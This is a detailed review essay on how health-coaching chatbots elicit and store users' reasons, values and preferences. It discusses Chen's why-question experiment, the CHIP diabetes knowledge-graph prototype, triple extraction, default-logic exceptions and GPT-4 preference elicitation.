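Finally, the deeper version of the question about the rain was also ruder, because asking John whether comfort matters more to him than his health is accusatory. The agent could have learned as much by asking what kind of exercise he would enjoy on a wet day. The participants may therefore have disliked the depth of the questions, the mention of values, or the accusation. Chen and colleagues suggest other possible explanations, including that values are too abstract, that people aren't used to such conversations, that the talk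 became personal too quickly or at the wrong moment, and that a request for a reason sounds like a request for a justification. We can't tell from the focus groups which of these explanations are right.

### Three ways to ask for a reason

In *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025) had 234 people talk to a chatbot about their own goals. The participants came from an online panel that pays people to take part in research, and about 83 per cent were under 35. Each named one health goal and three situations in which they might find it hard to keep to that goal. The chatbot picked one of these situations at random and asked about the reasons. It asked in one of three ways, which the researchers also assigned at random.

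The chatbot asked some participants a series of why-questions. It began with "What particular factors related to the situation influence your choice?" and then asked "Why is it important to you?", "What feeling does it give you?" and finally "Why is that?"

The model for this series was laddering, an interview method with roots in personality psychology that researchers have used to find out what consumers want from a product. The interviewer keeps asking why, so that the person moves from an attribute of the thing or situation to its consequence, and then to the value that makes the consequence matter. In the deeper conversation about the rain, it is raining (the attribute), so John would get wet (the consequence), and he minds because he values comfort. Laddering suits a semantic user model well because it supplies these relations along with the value, so the agent does not have to guess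 what threatens John's comfort.

The chatbot was a crude interviewer, though, because it followed a fixed script whatever the participant said. A human interviewer can ask why getting wet matters, but the chatbot asked why "it" was important, and the participant had to work out what "it" was. The question about feelings also interrupts the move from consequences to values. The experiment therefore tested four fixed questions loosely based on laddering, and a skilled interviewer might well have got more from the method.

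Other participants got focused questions. The chatbot said it would explore three aspects of the situation and defined each one. It asked "What social aspects in this situation contribute to your choice?", then asked the same question about contextual aspects, and finally asked "What personal values contribute to your choice in this situation?" As with the why-questions, participants typed free-form answers.

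The remaining participants got the focused questions as multiple choice. The social options included the other person's role, how often the two met and how formal their relationship was. The contextual options covered travel time, weather, timing and past behaviour. The value options came from a list of nine used in consumer research, including security, self-respect, warm relationships, and fun and enjoyment. This list has little in common with the seven values Berka's agent offered.

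At the end, the chatbot showed participants a summary of their reasons. They rated how accurate and complete it was, answered a questionnaire about the conversation, and responded to 16 statements that measured how much guilt, shame and pride they felt at that moment. Pride can be authentic, which people associate with accomplishment, or hubristic, which is closer to conceit.

| Average rating | Why-questions | Focused questions | Multiple choice |
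|---|---|---|---|
| Experience of the dialogue (1 to 7) | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| Completeness of the recap (1 to 5) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |
| Accuracy of the recap (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.06 | 3.96 |
| Guilt (1 to 5) | 3.02 | 2.95 | 2.74 |
| Shame (1 to 5) | 2.66 | 2.45 | 2.42 |
| Authentic pride (1 to 5) | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| Hubristic pride (1 to 5) | 2.36 | 2.48 | 2.60 |

This is a clear advance on the scripts because participants answered for themselves, about goals they had chosen. But they were explaining lapses they expected, not lapses that had just happened. Chen asked about a specific occasion to keep people from giving hypothetical reasons, but here the occasion was hypothetical too. In the dissertation, Chen concedes that participants had little at stake and were probably less emotionally engaged than people need to be to reveal deeply held values.

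### Guilt, shame and pride

Guilt and shame did not differ significantly between the three ways of asking, although the researchers had expected the why-questions to cause the strongest emotions. The only significant predictor of either was the person's general proneness to shame, measured beforehand. Each extra point of proneness went with 0.43 points more shame and 0.46 points more guilt. Authentic pride did differ. After the researchers allowed for motivation, it was 0.28 points lower with why-questions than with focused questions, and almost the same with multiple choice as with focused questions.

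The experiment is too small to show that the focus groups were wrong about guilt. Average guilt and shame were both highest with the why-questions, as the researchers had predicted. The gap between why-questions and multiple choice was 0.24 points for shame and 0.28 for guilt, not much smaller than the 0.33 for authentic pride. With 75 to 80 people in each group, an experiment will miss a real difference the size of the shame gap more often than it will detect it.

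The result for pride is only just statistically significant. The researchers tested four emotions and used an automatic procedure to select the variables in each analysis, and both practices make a chance finding more likely. The data fit a mild discouraging effect on all three emotions about as well as they fit an effect on pride alone.

Chen and colleagues measured emotions only after the conversation, so we can't tell how much guilt it caused. Participants had listed three ways they might fail before the chatbot asked for any reasons, and that may have already made some of them feel guilty. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair, but without an earlier measurement we can't tell whether the why-questions lowered pride or the other questions raised it.

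Chen and colleagues favour the first explanation. A bare "why" can sound like a demand for justification, and participants may have felt that the chatbot doubted the importance of their goals. The researchers cite work on how librarians interview readers, according to which such questions can provoke unhelpful or even hostile answers, and neutral wording with some context is better. The second explanation is also worth considering, because the focused and multiple-choice conversations both ended with a question about personal values. Those participants rated their pride shortly after thinking about what they stood for, whereas those who got the why-questions had just explained how the situation made them feel.

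On either explanation, the result is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of talking about values. The chatbot asked about values by name in two of the three kinds of conversation, and these left people prouder, and no more ashamed or guilty, than the kind that never used the word. The important factor seems to be who names the value. In the scripts, the agent named it for John, by telling him that enjoyment was important to him or by asking whether he put comfort before health. In the experiment, participants named their own values or picked them from a neutral list. The focused version also told them in advance what it would ask about, which may have prevented the confusion that some readers of the scripts felt.

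This is only a conjecture, because it rests on a comparison between two very different studies. A simple test would compare two versions of one chatbot that ask the same questions, where one suggests a value and the other lets the user name it. The result would also matter for the confirmation step, because an agent that infers a value has to state it to the user to check it, and the focus groups disliked remarks of this kind. Chen suggests a gentler approach, in which the agent mentions reasons a person might have for resisting its advice and accepts them without judgement.

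### Who preferred which questions

The average ratings for the experience were all only just above 4, the middle of the scale. The why-questions scored lowest, 0.4 points below the focused ones in the researchers' analysis. The researchers explain this by saying that open questions take more time and thought.

That figure describes only participants with a university degree, because the analysis allowed the effect of the questions to vary with education. Graduates gave the why-questions 4.02 and the focused questions 4.42. People whose education had ended with high school gave the why-questions 4.43, the focused questions 4.25, and multiple choice the highest score, 4.55. Only 17 people in this group got the why-questions, so the reversal may not replicate. It makes sense, however, since "contextual aspects" is a researcher's phrase and "Why is that?" is something anyone might say. A health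 coach has to work for people of every level of education, and a designer who went by the overall averages would choose the focused questions without noticing that the why-questions may suit people with less education better.

The experiment's clearest result was that participants rated the multiple-choice recap 0.41 points lower for completeness than the recap from focused questions, while why-questions and focused questions hardly differed. This contradicts the paper's conclusion, which attributes the lower completeness to the open why-questions. The researchers had predicted that fixed options would keep people from saying all they wanted to.

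The problem may lie more with these particular lists than with multiple choice in general. Participants described obstacles that included lack of motivation, lack of energy, their mood and lack of time. The contextual options did not cover the first three, except through "other" under some headings. Someone too tired to cook could report the weather, the travel time or the day of the week, but had no specific option for tiredness. The social options described the relationship with another person but not what that person had done. A participant could record how often they met their friends and how formal they were with each other, but not that the friends had ordered pizza. The list of values did not include health or comfort. One participant, who was going to miss the gym because of illness, selected "contact frequency" as a factor. A list compiled from the reasons people typed in this experiment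 would probably have scored better.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent offer options first and then let users add to them in their own words. Asking for a free answer first, as Bond's study of business students did, would keep the options from influencing what people say, and their answers would show the designers which options were missing.

### What people said

The researchers read every typed answer and noted whether it contained information that the participant had not already given in the conversation. If it did, they also noted whether that information concerned a social aspect, a contextual aspect or a value. A second person checked a third of the material. The analysis did not include multiple-choice answers, so it did not test the researchers' prediction that lists would be the most effective way to obtain these kinds of information.

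The last column of the table multiplies the two before it, which gives the share of all answers that added a value.

| Question | Answers with new information | Of these, answers naming a value | All answers adding a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why-questions: factors | 83% | 3% | 2% |
| Why-questions: importance | 62% | 23% | 14% |
| Why-questions: feeling | 79% | 3% | 2% |
| Why-questions: final "why" | 27% | 29% | 8% |
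| Focused: social aspects | 82% | not coded | – |
| Focused: contextual aspects | 56% | not coded | – |
| Focused: personal values | 51% | 30% | 15% |

Nearly three quarters of the answers to the final "why" added nothing. Participants may have run out of reasons or patience, or may not have known what "that" referred to. The few who did add something named a value more often than in reply to any earlier why-question. Asking again therefore brought out some values, but only about one participant in thirteen gave a new one at this point, and everyone had to answer the question.

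Chen and colleagues conclude that specific questions are better at obtaining specific information. This is certainly true of social aspects, where the focused question produced new information in 39 per cent of answers, compared with 5 per cent for the general question about factors. The advantage was small for contextual information, at 15 per cent against 11, and there was hardly any for values. The question that asked for personal values by name, after defining them, added a value in 15 per cent of answers, and "Why is it important to you?" did so in 14 per cent. The researchers see a larger advantage because they compare the focused question with an average over all four why-questions, two of which asked about factors and feelings.

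Few people named a new value when the chatbot asked them for one. The coding may be partly responsible, since a participant who had already talked about health and then gave it as a value would not have been counted as naming a new one. But Berka's participants also struggled with the word "value", and a definition may not be enough to make people comfortable with it.

In about 15 per cent of the answers to the why-questions, participants explained why they had set the goal, not why they would fail to keep to it. The "it" in the questions was ambiguous and allowed either reading. One participant wrote "So that I can take care of my beloved ones". Out of context, this could be a reason to exercise, because healthy people are better able to look after their families, or a reason to skip exercise and stay at home with them. An agent that guessed wrong would record that missing the gym promotes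 a value that going to the gym promotes. Such ambiguity matters more for a user model than for a study. The researchers kept these answers because they could still learn something about the person from them, but an agent would have to ask which reason the person meant before it stored anything.

### Reasons the researchers had not planned for

Chen and colleagues sorted much of what people said in reply to the why-questions into seven topics other than values and what they classed as social or contextual. Two were constraints: personal ones that are hard to change, such as a health condition, and outside ones, such as the demands of a job. Three more were preferences and priorities, norms and obligations, and beliefs. The last two were the practical and emotional outcomes of what the person did, though the chatbot had asked directly about feelings.

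The researchers suggest that an agent should ask about lasting constraints in its first conversation with the user, and use later conversations to ask about the passing circumstances behind each lapse. That way, a person with a bad knee doesn't have to mention it after every missed run.

The topics also expose a weakness in laddering. The method assumes that every ladder leads to a value, but Chen and colleagues point out that some preferences have no deeper meaning. John may dislike yoga for no further reason. A ladder can also end at a practical outcome. One participant answered "I will go to jail for negligence", which is a powerful reason and needs no further "why". If the agent keeps asking in such cases, the user will either lose patience or make up a value, which will go into the user model with the real ones.

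Some answers were too vague to be a starting point for finding deeper reasons. When someone says "I don't have time", the researchers propose that the agent first ask for details, such as what took up the time. That might be enough to find a better hour for the workout, whatever the person's values are.

The researchers then looked at which topics led to values. When participants' first answers dealt with a social aspect, 43 per cent of the topics that came up next were values. The figure was 40 per cent after an obligation, 33 per cent after a contextual aspect and 29 per cent after a practical outcome. After preferences, people tended to move on to practical outcomes or more preferences. After a feeling, the new information in their next answer was most often about values. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent ask first about obstacles, then about preferences and practical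 outcomes, then about obligations, beliefs and feelings, and finally about values. They expect the agent to change this order as the conversation requires.

About 75 people got the why-questions, and only around four of them added a social aspect in their first answer, so the 43 per cent represents a handful of replies at most. The next question, "Why is it important to you?", also prompts people to name a value whatever they have just said. Everyone got the same questions in the same order, so the effect of the topic can't be separated from the effect of the question. Starting with concrete obstacles and approaching values through them seems sensible, but a designer should treat this as an idea to test.

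### Rating a recap of one's own answers

Participants rated the recap about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, regardless of how the chatbot asked its questions. But the chatbot produced the recap by inserting the participant's own answers into a template, without interpreting them. If someone typed that they were tired, the recap reported that they were tired. The three recaps could therefore have scored the same even if one set of questions had produced far more useful answers than the others. The ratings don't establish that an agent can choose the most pleasant way to ask without losing accuracy.

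A recap can accurately repeat what a participant said, such as "I don't have time", without helping a coach decide what to suggest. The recap for the participant who was ill presumably listed "contact frequency" accurately, but an agent that acted on it would have looked for a social solution when the problem was illness.

The completeness rating is more informative, since participants had to compare the recap with everything they knew about their reasons. But they judged completeness by their own standard rather than the agent's. Recaps from the why-questions scored 4.12, though those conversations had produced very little of the social and contextual information the researchers wanted. Recaps from the multiple-choice questions scored lowest, though those questions covered all the headings. Participants presumably cared whether the recap contained the reason they had in mind. A coach also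 has to know what would need to change for them to keep to their goal, and users may not notice when a recap leaves this out.

Some of the variation in the ratings came from the participants and their situations. People who were more motivated to reach their goal gave higher ratings for completeness and for the experience of the conversation, and they reported more pride. Those who had described more realistic situations rated the recap as more accurate but enjoyed the conversation less. The effect on enjoyment is small, and the experiment did not vary realism to test it. Still, if people enjoy the conversation less when the lapse is more real, the experiment may have made all three kinds of question look more agreeable than they would be after an actual missed workout.

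To find out whether the answers were useful, the researchers would have had to let an agent act on them, and their design already had most of what this required. Each participant named three difficult situations and discussed only one. An agent could have used the reasons from that conversation to suggest something for the other two, such as a shorter workout or a different day. The participant could then have compared these suggestions with those of an agent that knew only the goal, without being told which was which. If participants preferred suggestions based on the why-questions to the goal-only ones more often than they preferred suggestions based on the lists, the extra effort of answering might be worthwhile. If neither kind did better than the goal-only suggestions, designers would know that people can rate a recap highly and still get no better help.

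## Turning a diabetes patient's answers into a knowledge graph

To give advice based on an answer such as "I don't have time", an agent must store it in a form that a program can reason with. *Intelligent Support Systems for Lifestyle Change* (Chen, Baez Santamaria and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype that does this for people with type 2 diabetes, which doctors treat partly through diet and exercise. The prototype turns what a patient says into a knowledge graph, a network of facts that a program can search. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Pedro, like, walking).

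The developers work at several Dutch universities and at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Their software is now called CHIP, the Collaborative Hybrid Intelligence Platform. "Hybrid intelligence" means combining the strengths of people and machines. In CHIP, for example, doctors help supply the medical knowledge.

### From "I love walking" to a recommendation

The prototype has five components. A dialogue component asks questions according to fixed rules, and an extractor turns the answers into triples. The user graph holds facts about the patient, including preferences, values, weight and blood sugar. Chen adds the patient's social support, appointments and doctor's advice to this list. A medical graph contains general knowledge about diabetes and which treatments suit which patients. A reasoning engine uses both graphs to decide what to do next.

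Suppose a patient called Pedro says "I love walking". Chen and colleagues print only the triple (Pedro, like, walking), so the other triples in this table are invented examples.

| Component | What happens | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The agent asks Pedro what exercise he enjoys, and he says "I love walking" | None yet |
| Extraction | His name replaces "I", and a standard relation replaces "love" | (Pedro, like, walking) |
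| User graph | The new triple joins his health data | (Pedro, like, walking), (Pedro, has, high blood sugar) |
| Medical graph | General knowledge becomes relevant | (high blood sugar, calls for, physical activity), (walking, is a kind of, physical activity) |
| Reasoning engine | The engine picks a type of treatment, then an action of that type | (Pedro, needs, physical activity), (Pedro, should try, walking) |

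According to *Collaborative hybrid intelligence platform CHIP* (den Hengst, Alaka and Kamphorst, 2026), the chat interface sends the extractor the patient's name and the time along with each sentence, so the extractor can tell who "I" refers to. A template or a language model then turns the engine's decision into a reply. The engine can also decide to ask a question if the user graph lacks information it needs, much as Berka's agent looked for gaps in its tree.

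The engine recommends exercise because of Pedro's blood sugar, and uses his love of walking only to choose which exercise. The prototype therefore puts the patient's interest first, in the terms of Gabriel's list, and uses preferences to choose among the ways of serving it. Most patients would probably accept this from a diabetes coach. But if Pedro hated every form of exercise, his preferences would not help the engine choose one. Chen also gives no rule for cases where a preference and a value conflict. For example, Pedro may love walking but also want to spend time with his children, who would rather swim.

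Nobody seems to have published a trial of whether the graph matches what patients want. Chen and colleagues showed the prototype at a conference in 2024, where visitors could talk to it and watch its graphs change. In a later abstract with the same title, they report that the audience received it positively and that some visitors wanted to help improve the user graph. But conference visitors are not patients, and they didn't have to live with the advice. The team also planned to test the system on simulated users, which are language models that play the part of patients, but Chen's dissertation still lists this as future work. In January 2026, den Hengst and colleagues described tests with real users as something the platform could support. In June, Vossen (2026) presented a related approach in *Coaching Diabetes Patients by Conversational AI through Event-centric Knowledge Graphs*. So far,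 the researchers have mostly measured one component, the extractor.

### Finding triples in a conversation

CHIP's standard extractor uses hand-written rules. A master's thesis written for the project, *Conversational Triple Extraction for Diabetes Healthcare Management Using Synthetic Data* (Ntanavaras, 2024), tested one way such rules can work. A parser first works out the grammar of the sentence. The rules then take the main verb as the relation, and its subject and object as the other two parts of the triple. "I enjoy long walks" becomes (I, enjoy, long walks), and the program only has to replace "I" with Pedro's name.

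People rarely answer questions in such complete sentences. Vossen, Báez Santamaría and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting triples from dialogues for conversational social agents*, give the example of someone who is asked "do you have kids?" and replies "No, I sadly do not". The word "kids" appears only in the question, so the extractor has to combine the two turns. Vossen and colleagues attach three numbers to the resulting triple (speaker, have, kids). Polarity is −1 because the speaker denies having kids, certainty is 1, and sentiment is −1 because of "sadly".

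A person can also say no without using a negative word. When asked about wanting to live in New York, one speaker answers that the city is too busy and loud. The extractor must recognise that "the city" is New York and that the answer probably means no. Vossen and colleagues give this denial a certainty of only 0.5. Another speaker, when asked about watching a new drama that evening, says they have no time to start a series. This answer has negative polarity but positive sentiment, because the speaker would probably like to watch the drama. A health coach needs the same distinction, since a patient who has no time for walks needs different help from one who dislikes them.

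The sentiment score could also record how much Pedro likes walking. The triple (Pedro, like, walking) would be the same if he had only said that walking was all right. But a program that used only the sentiment score could get a preference wrong. Vossen and colleagues code "john doesn't hate fashion" as (John, hate, fashion) with a polarity of −1 and a sentiment of −1, so the program would record that John dislikes fashion, when he may be indifferent to it.

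Pronouns and mentions of family members cause a different error, in which the system records a fact about the wrong person. If Pedro says "My wife takes insulin", he is the speaker, but the fact is about his wife. *MedGraph* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract facts from medical conversations. Its instructions require the model to identify whose health each statement concerns before extracting anything, because people often consult a doctor on behalf of a relative.

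Values are the hardest to extract because people often imply them without naming them. Suppose Pedro says he walks with his grandchildren every Sunday and wouldn't miss it for anything. He probably values family, but grammatical rules can't extract that. A language model could infer it, though designers may not want it to. *SKG-Eval* (2026), a method for evaluating long conversations, uses an extraction prompt that prohibits inferring anything the text does not directly state. This keeps out invented values, but also real ones that people only imply. Few people in Chen's chatbot experiment named a new value even when asked for one, so a graph that contains only what patients say outright will tend to have many activities and few values.

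### How often the extractors were right

Ntanavaras compared hand-written rules with two language models. Conversations between patients and carers are confidential, so GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was used to generate artificial ones. It generated life stories for 16 fictional patients aged 55 to 75, with Dutch, Moroccan, Surinamese or Turkish backgrounds, and then 16 conversations for each patient. Ntanavaras and two linguists labelled the words in a test set of about 800 sentences as belonging to a subject, a relation, an object or none of these. All three labelled 200 of the sentences, and Ntanavaras labelled the rest.

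One model was BERT, a small language model that Ntanavaras trained on about 3,000 labelled sentences. The other was GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, which received the human labellers' instructions and some examples but no training for the task. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of an extractor's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. A perfect score is 1.

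| F1 score | Rules | BERT | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of single words | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Subjects | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Relations | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Objects | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Complete triples | 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

The thesis also gives a score of 0.32 for the rules on single words, which contradicts its table, but the rules score lowest with either figure. The abstract reports only the single-word scores, which include credit for leaving irrelevant words unlabeled and make BERT and GPT-4o look equally good. A knowledge graph needs complete triples, because a coach can't act on knowing that Pedro avoids something without knowing what it is. On complete triples, GPT-4o did far better than BERT, but its score of 0.36 is still too low to use the graph without checking it.

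The rules failed partly because they could not filter out irrelevant sentences. For example, they produced a triple from "I will think about that". The human labellers had marked only sentences with significant information about managing diabetes, and GPT-4o received the same instructions. Running the rules on only the relevant sentences would have been fairer. BERT was at a disadvantage because it learned from any mistakes in its training labels. GPT-4o had produced those labels because Ntanavaras had no time to label the sentences by hand.

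The method of building triples from the labels is also flawed, because it joins all the words in a sentence that have the same label. Even if the extractor labelled every word correctly, "I like walking but hate yoga" would become something like (I, like hate, walking yoga). This matters for a user model because people often mention a preference and its exception in the same sentence.

These scores also don't measure how well the extractors capture what patients want. The test included the agent's sentences because there would have been too few from the patients alone. In one, the agent says that fasting during Ramadan can be a challenge, which is general knowledge, not a fact about the patient. The artificial patients also used complete English sentences. Real patients would mostly use Dutch, leave sentences unfinished and misspell words, and Ntanavaras expects the extractors to do worse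 on such input.

A month later, Vossen and colleagues published a comparison of five extractors, ranging from a hand-written grammar to Llama 3.2, an open language model. They tested the extractors on everyday conversation, using 331 single statements and questions and 179 three-turn dialogues. On single turns, at most 51 per cent of the complete triples an extractor produced were correct, and scores were much lower when the information was spread over several turns. A perfect score is probably out of reach, since people also disagree about the right answer. In a pilot, the researchers' own annotations agreed on complete triples with an F1 score of 0.77.

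Both comparisons are from 2024. Current language models are much more capable and would probably handle most of the negations, pronouns and split answers that these extractors got wrong. But they still can't extract a value that Pedro hasn't expressed, or tell from one sentence whether he will love walking next winter.

### Storing the source and the date

A triple doesn't record who said something or when. (Pedro, like, walking) could come from Pedro last week or from his daughter two years ago. Chen and colleagues solve this with named graphs, which label a triple or group of triples so that the label can be the subject of further triples. If statement 17 contains (Pedro, like, walking), the graph can also contain (statement 17, said by, Pedro) and (statement 17, said on, 3 June). One labelled statement can be part of another, so the graph can also represent Pedro's report of what his doctor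 said. A similar triple could record whether Pedro confirmed the statement, a detail that the assistants described earlier tended to lose.

The date helps determine which facts are still current. If Pedro weighed 92 kilos in March and 88 in June, the June figure is his current weight. But if he said in March that he liked walking and in June that he liked cycling, both can still be true. The prompt in *SKG-Eval* has the language model mark every fact as either "exclusive" or "additive", which fits this distinction. Preferences can be either, since "I like cycling" doesn't mean Pedro has stopped liking walking, but "Cycling is my favourite exercise" replaces an earlier favourite.

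### Checking a patient's report against a glucose monitor

*Detecting Patient Information Conflicts through Conflict Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* (van Paridon, 2025), a bachelor's project at Delft, adds a component to CHIP that looks for conflicts in the user graph. The component stores a time with every triple and uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which repeatedly measures the patient's blood sugar.

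Van Paridon wrote three rules by hand: blood sugar should fall after exercise, rise after a meal and fall after insulin. For exercise, the rule is a > b + ε, where a is the reading before, b is the reading after, and ε is a margin that excludes trivial changes. The margin is 0.14 millimoles per litre for strenuous exercise, 0.09 for light exercise, 2.3 for food and 2.0 for insulin.

van Paridon's poster for the project gives the example of John, who says he went running between eight and nine. His blood sugar was 5.4 at both times. To satisfy the rule, the first reading would have to be above 5.54, so the system reports a conflict.

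The system was tested on one invented case for each rule, and in every case it caught the false report and accepted the corrected one. This shows that the program applies its rules correctly, but not that a patient whose answers break a rule has reported something false. John, for example, may have eaten a banana before his run. The margin of 0.14 is also less than 3 per cent of his reading, so a small measurement error could decide whether the system accepts his report. Van Paridon acknowledges that real data would be noisier and that the margins should vary from patient to patient.

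Den Hengst and colleagues describe this line of research as detecting deception and self-deception. That is a risky way for a coach to approach its users. On the poster, the system answers John with "CONFLICT!! Not Possible!" If he did go running, he may not bother to report his next run. It would be better to ask whether he had eaten anything beforehand, and his answer might also supply the missing fact.

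The agent can use a monitor to check only claims about what a patient has done, not Pedro's claim that he loves walking. If he later turns down a walk, the agent has to work out whether he has changed his mind or his preference has an exception.

### Letting an exception override a preference

Suppose Pedro likes running, but not in the rain. If the agent stores both (Pedro, like, running) and (Pedro, dislike, running), its graph contradicts itself. If it deletes the preference on the first wet day, it will not suggest running on a dry day. In *Using Default Logic to Create Adaptable User Models for Behavior Support Agents*, Wolff, de Boer and colleagues (2024) propose a better solution based on default logic, a formal logic for conclusions that hold unless there is information against them.

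A default rule has a prerequisite, a justification and a consequent. If the agent knows that the prerequisite is true, and nothing it knows contradicts the justification, it concludes the consequent. Pedro's preference and its exception would be two such rules:

- Running rule: with no prerequisite, if running is consistent with everything else, suggest running.
- Rain rule: if it is raining, and not running is consistent with everything else, do not suggest running.

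On a dry day, the rain rule's prerequisite is not met, so the agent applies the running rule and suggests a run. On a wet day, either rule could apply, and applying one blocks the other. Ordinary default logic therefore allows the agent to conclude either that Pedro should run or that he should not. Wolff and colleagues resolve this by ranking the rules. The agent must apply the rain rule, or establish that it does not apply, before considering the running rule, so on a wet day it concludes that Pedro should not run. His preference stays in the user model and takes effect again when the rain stops.

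In the researchers' example, the user wants to exercise once a day. The agent can schedule jogging or reading in the morning or afternoon, and the gym only in the morning. At first it finds three suitable schedules, all of which include jogging. Once it knows that it is raining and that the user doesn't jog in the rain, the only suitable schedule is the gym in the morning and reading in the afternoon. Reading all day would also avoid the rain, but it would not meet the user's goal. The exception changes the type of exercise but not the goal of exercising, which is what John wanted when he turned down his run in the rain.

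*Defining an Adaptable Framework for Behaviour Support Agents in Default Logic* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller version of the proposal. It ranks all rules about the situation first, then rules about goals, then rules about actions. In its example, the agent is supposed to choose a harder workout for a user with raised blood pressure. The user prefers yoga to walking, and running to weight training. The agent recommends running because yoga is not hard enough. As in the diabetes prototype, the user's health determines the kind of exercise, and their preferences determine the rest.

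The logic defines precisely what the agent should do once it knows the user's reason, but finding out that reason is difficult. If Pedro says "I don't want to run today", he could mean any of the following, and each meaning calls for a different update.

| What Pedro means | Update to the user model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| He never runs in the rain | Add the rain rule and rank it above the running rule | Running returns on dry days |
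| He is too ill to exercise | Add "no exercise" as a fact | No exercise, and possibly no exercise goal |
| He wonders if he could do something else | Add a plan without running and keep the old ones | Running remains an option |
| He now prefers the gym | Reverse the ranking of running and the gym | The gym comes first |
| He has given up the goal | Remove the goal | The agent no longer has to include exercise |

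Wolff and colleagues assume that the agent can identify the right case by talking to the user, and they refer to the alignment dialogues for this. But the studies of those dialogues show how easily people give vague answers or misunderstand the question. A wrong guess about the case can do more harm than a bad suggestion for one evening. For example, when the agent learns that Pedro is ill and can't exercise, it may have to delete his goal of daily exercise to keep its knowledge consistent, and someone has to restore the goal when he recovers. Treating illness as an exception, like rain, would avoid this.

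The rain rule also leaves out the value behind it, such as comfort, so the agent would still suggest a run on a freezing dry evening. Wolff and colleagues mention values as a possible extension. They have not built an agent that uses the logic, and CHIP's standard reasoner works with simpler rules and database queries. A designer could instead write the exception as an ordinary sentence and let a language model interpret it. That would be much easier but would not guarantee that the exception always takes priority.

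Den Hengst and colleagues suggest that an agent could discover exceptions by itself. It might compare the weather with records of a user's movements, guess that he likes cycling except when it is pouring, and test the guess in conversation. Their sample line is "I wouldn't want to be caught in this kind of weather, would you?" This saves the user from explaining himself, but it invites him to agree. Someone who doesn't mind the rain might say "no, not really" out of politeness, and the agent would record a false exception. "Would you still cycle in this?" is just as short and doesn't suggest the answer.

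## Language models that write their own questions

The agents described so far ask questions that their designers wrote, and most of them must fit the answers into a tree or a graph. A language model can write its own questions and use the answers without such a structure. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write its questions during the conversation and then predict each person's choices directly from that conversation. They call this generative active task elicitation (GATE). They first posted the study in 2023, so it describes a model several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated it with 2026 models.

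Instructions often leave out details that a program needs. Someone who tells a program that they like reading about tennis may want tournament news or advice on their own serve, but they may not think to say which, because they don't know what the program will have to decide. A language model that interviews the user can detect the omission and write a question about it.

### How the loop works

GPT-4 receives a description of its task, such as finding out which articles someone wants to read, together with the conversation so far. Its instructions are to write the single most informative question it can, to keep it short and free of jargon, and to cover something new. After the user replies, GPT-4 receives the updated transcript and writes another question. The questions stop after five minutes. GPT-4 then receives a new case, such as an article, and estimates the probability that the user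 would say yes to it, using the transcript as its only model of the user.

Li and colleagues express the aim as minimising α·C(s) + β·A(f, f̂(s)), averaged over users. s is everything the user tells the agent, and C(s) measures the time and effort this takes them. The function f gives the user's own judgements, f̂(s) gives the model's predictions from s, and A measures how far apart the two are. The weights α and β set how much effort an improvement is worth. The formula resembles Chen's conjectured trade-off between privacy, effort and correctness, but leaves out privacy. GPT-4 calculated none of these quantities and chose its questions without working out what each answer would reveal. The researchers fixed the time at five minutes and compared the accuracy of the predictions.

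The researchers tried three question formats. In the first, GPT-4 invented an example case, such as an article about yoga and mental health, and asked whether the user would be interested in it. In the second, it asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user enjoys articles about health and wellness. In the third, it asked open questions, such as what hobbies the user has and what makes them captivating. Users could answer at any length in all three. In early trials the researchers also allowed an unrestricted conversation, but the model repeated itself or followed the user's latest remark and strayed from its task.

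### Articles, stolen bread and email addresses

After the interview, participants judged a set of cases, and the model was not given their answers. In the first task, they said which of 16 newspaper and magazine articles they would like to read, based on each one's source, title and short description. In the second, they decided in which of 28 situations it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. In the third, they said which of 54 strings looked like well-formed email addresses.

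The email task has little to do with what users want. Li and colleagues told participants to go by their intuition about what an email address looks like, and they present the task as a way to find out what a user understands. A support agent may need to know that too, but only the first two tasks test whether the method can capture preferences or moral views.

The table shows how many people used each method. Each of the 388 participants used one method for one task.

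| What the user did | Articles | Bread | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged real articles picked at random | 30 | – | – |
| Judged real articles picked for variety | 31 | – | – |
| Wrote a paragraph of instructions | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Judged example cases invented by GPT-4 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Answered GPT-4's yes-or-no questions | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| Answered GPT-4's open questions | 31 | 31 | 19 |

The first three rows are the methods GATE was compared against. People had up to five minutes either to judge real articles or to write instructions. GPT-4 made the predictions in every case, so the methods differed only in the information it was given.

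### Working out the score

The basic score, p(correct), is the probability the model assigned to the answer the user chose. Suppose a reader named Ana tells GPT-4 during the interview that she plays tennis, and one of the test articles is about a champion's serve. GPT-4 put the chance that she would want to read it at 0.5 before the interview and 0.8 afterwards. The score for this article therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.8 if Ana says yes, and falls from 0.5 to 0.2 if she says no.

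The researchers averaged these changes over all the test cases. They also had GPT-4 make its predictions from the transcript as it stood after each minute, and they used the area under the resulting curve as their main measure. In this invented example, two interviews reach the same gain at different speeds:

| Average gain after | 1 min | 2 min | 3 min | 4 min | 5 min | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
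| Quick interview | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Slow interview | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

A quick interview scores far higher than a slow one that leaves the agent equally well informed. Speed matters for a website that someone may visit once, but for a coach that someone will use for a year, how well informed the agent is at the end is more relevant. GATE's formats were generally still ahead after five minutes, but the differences were not always statistically significant. GPT-4 seems to have quickly learned most of what it could use.

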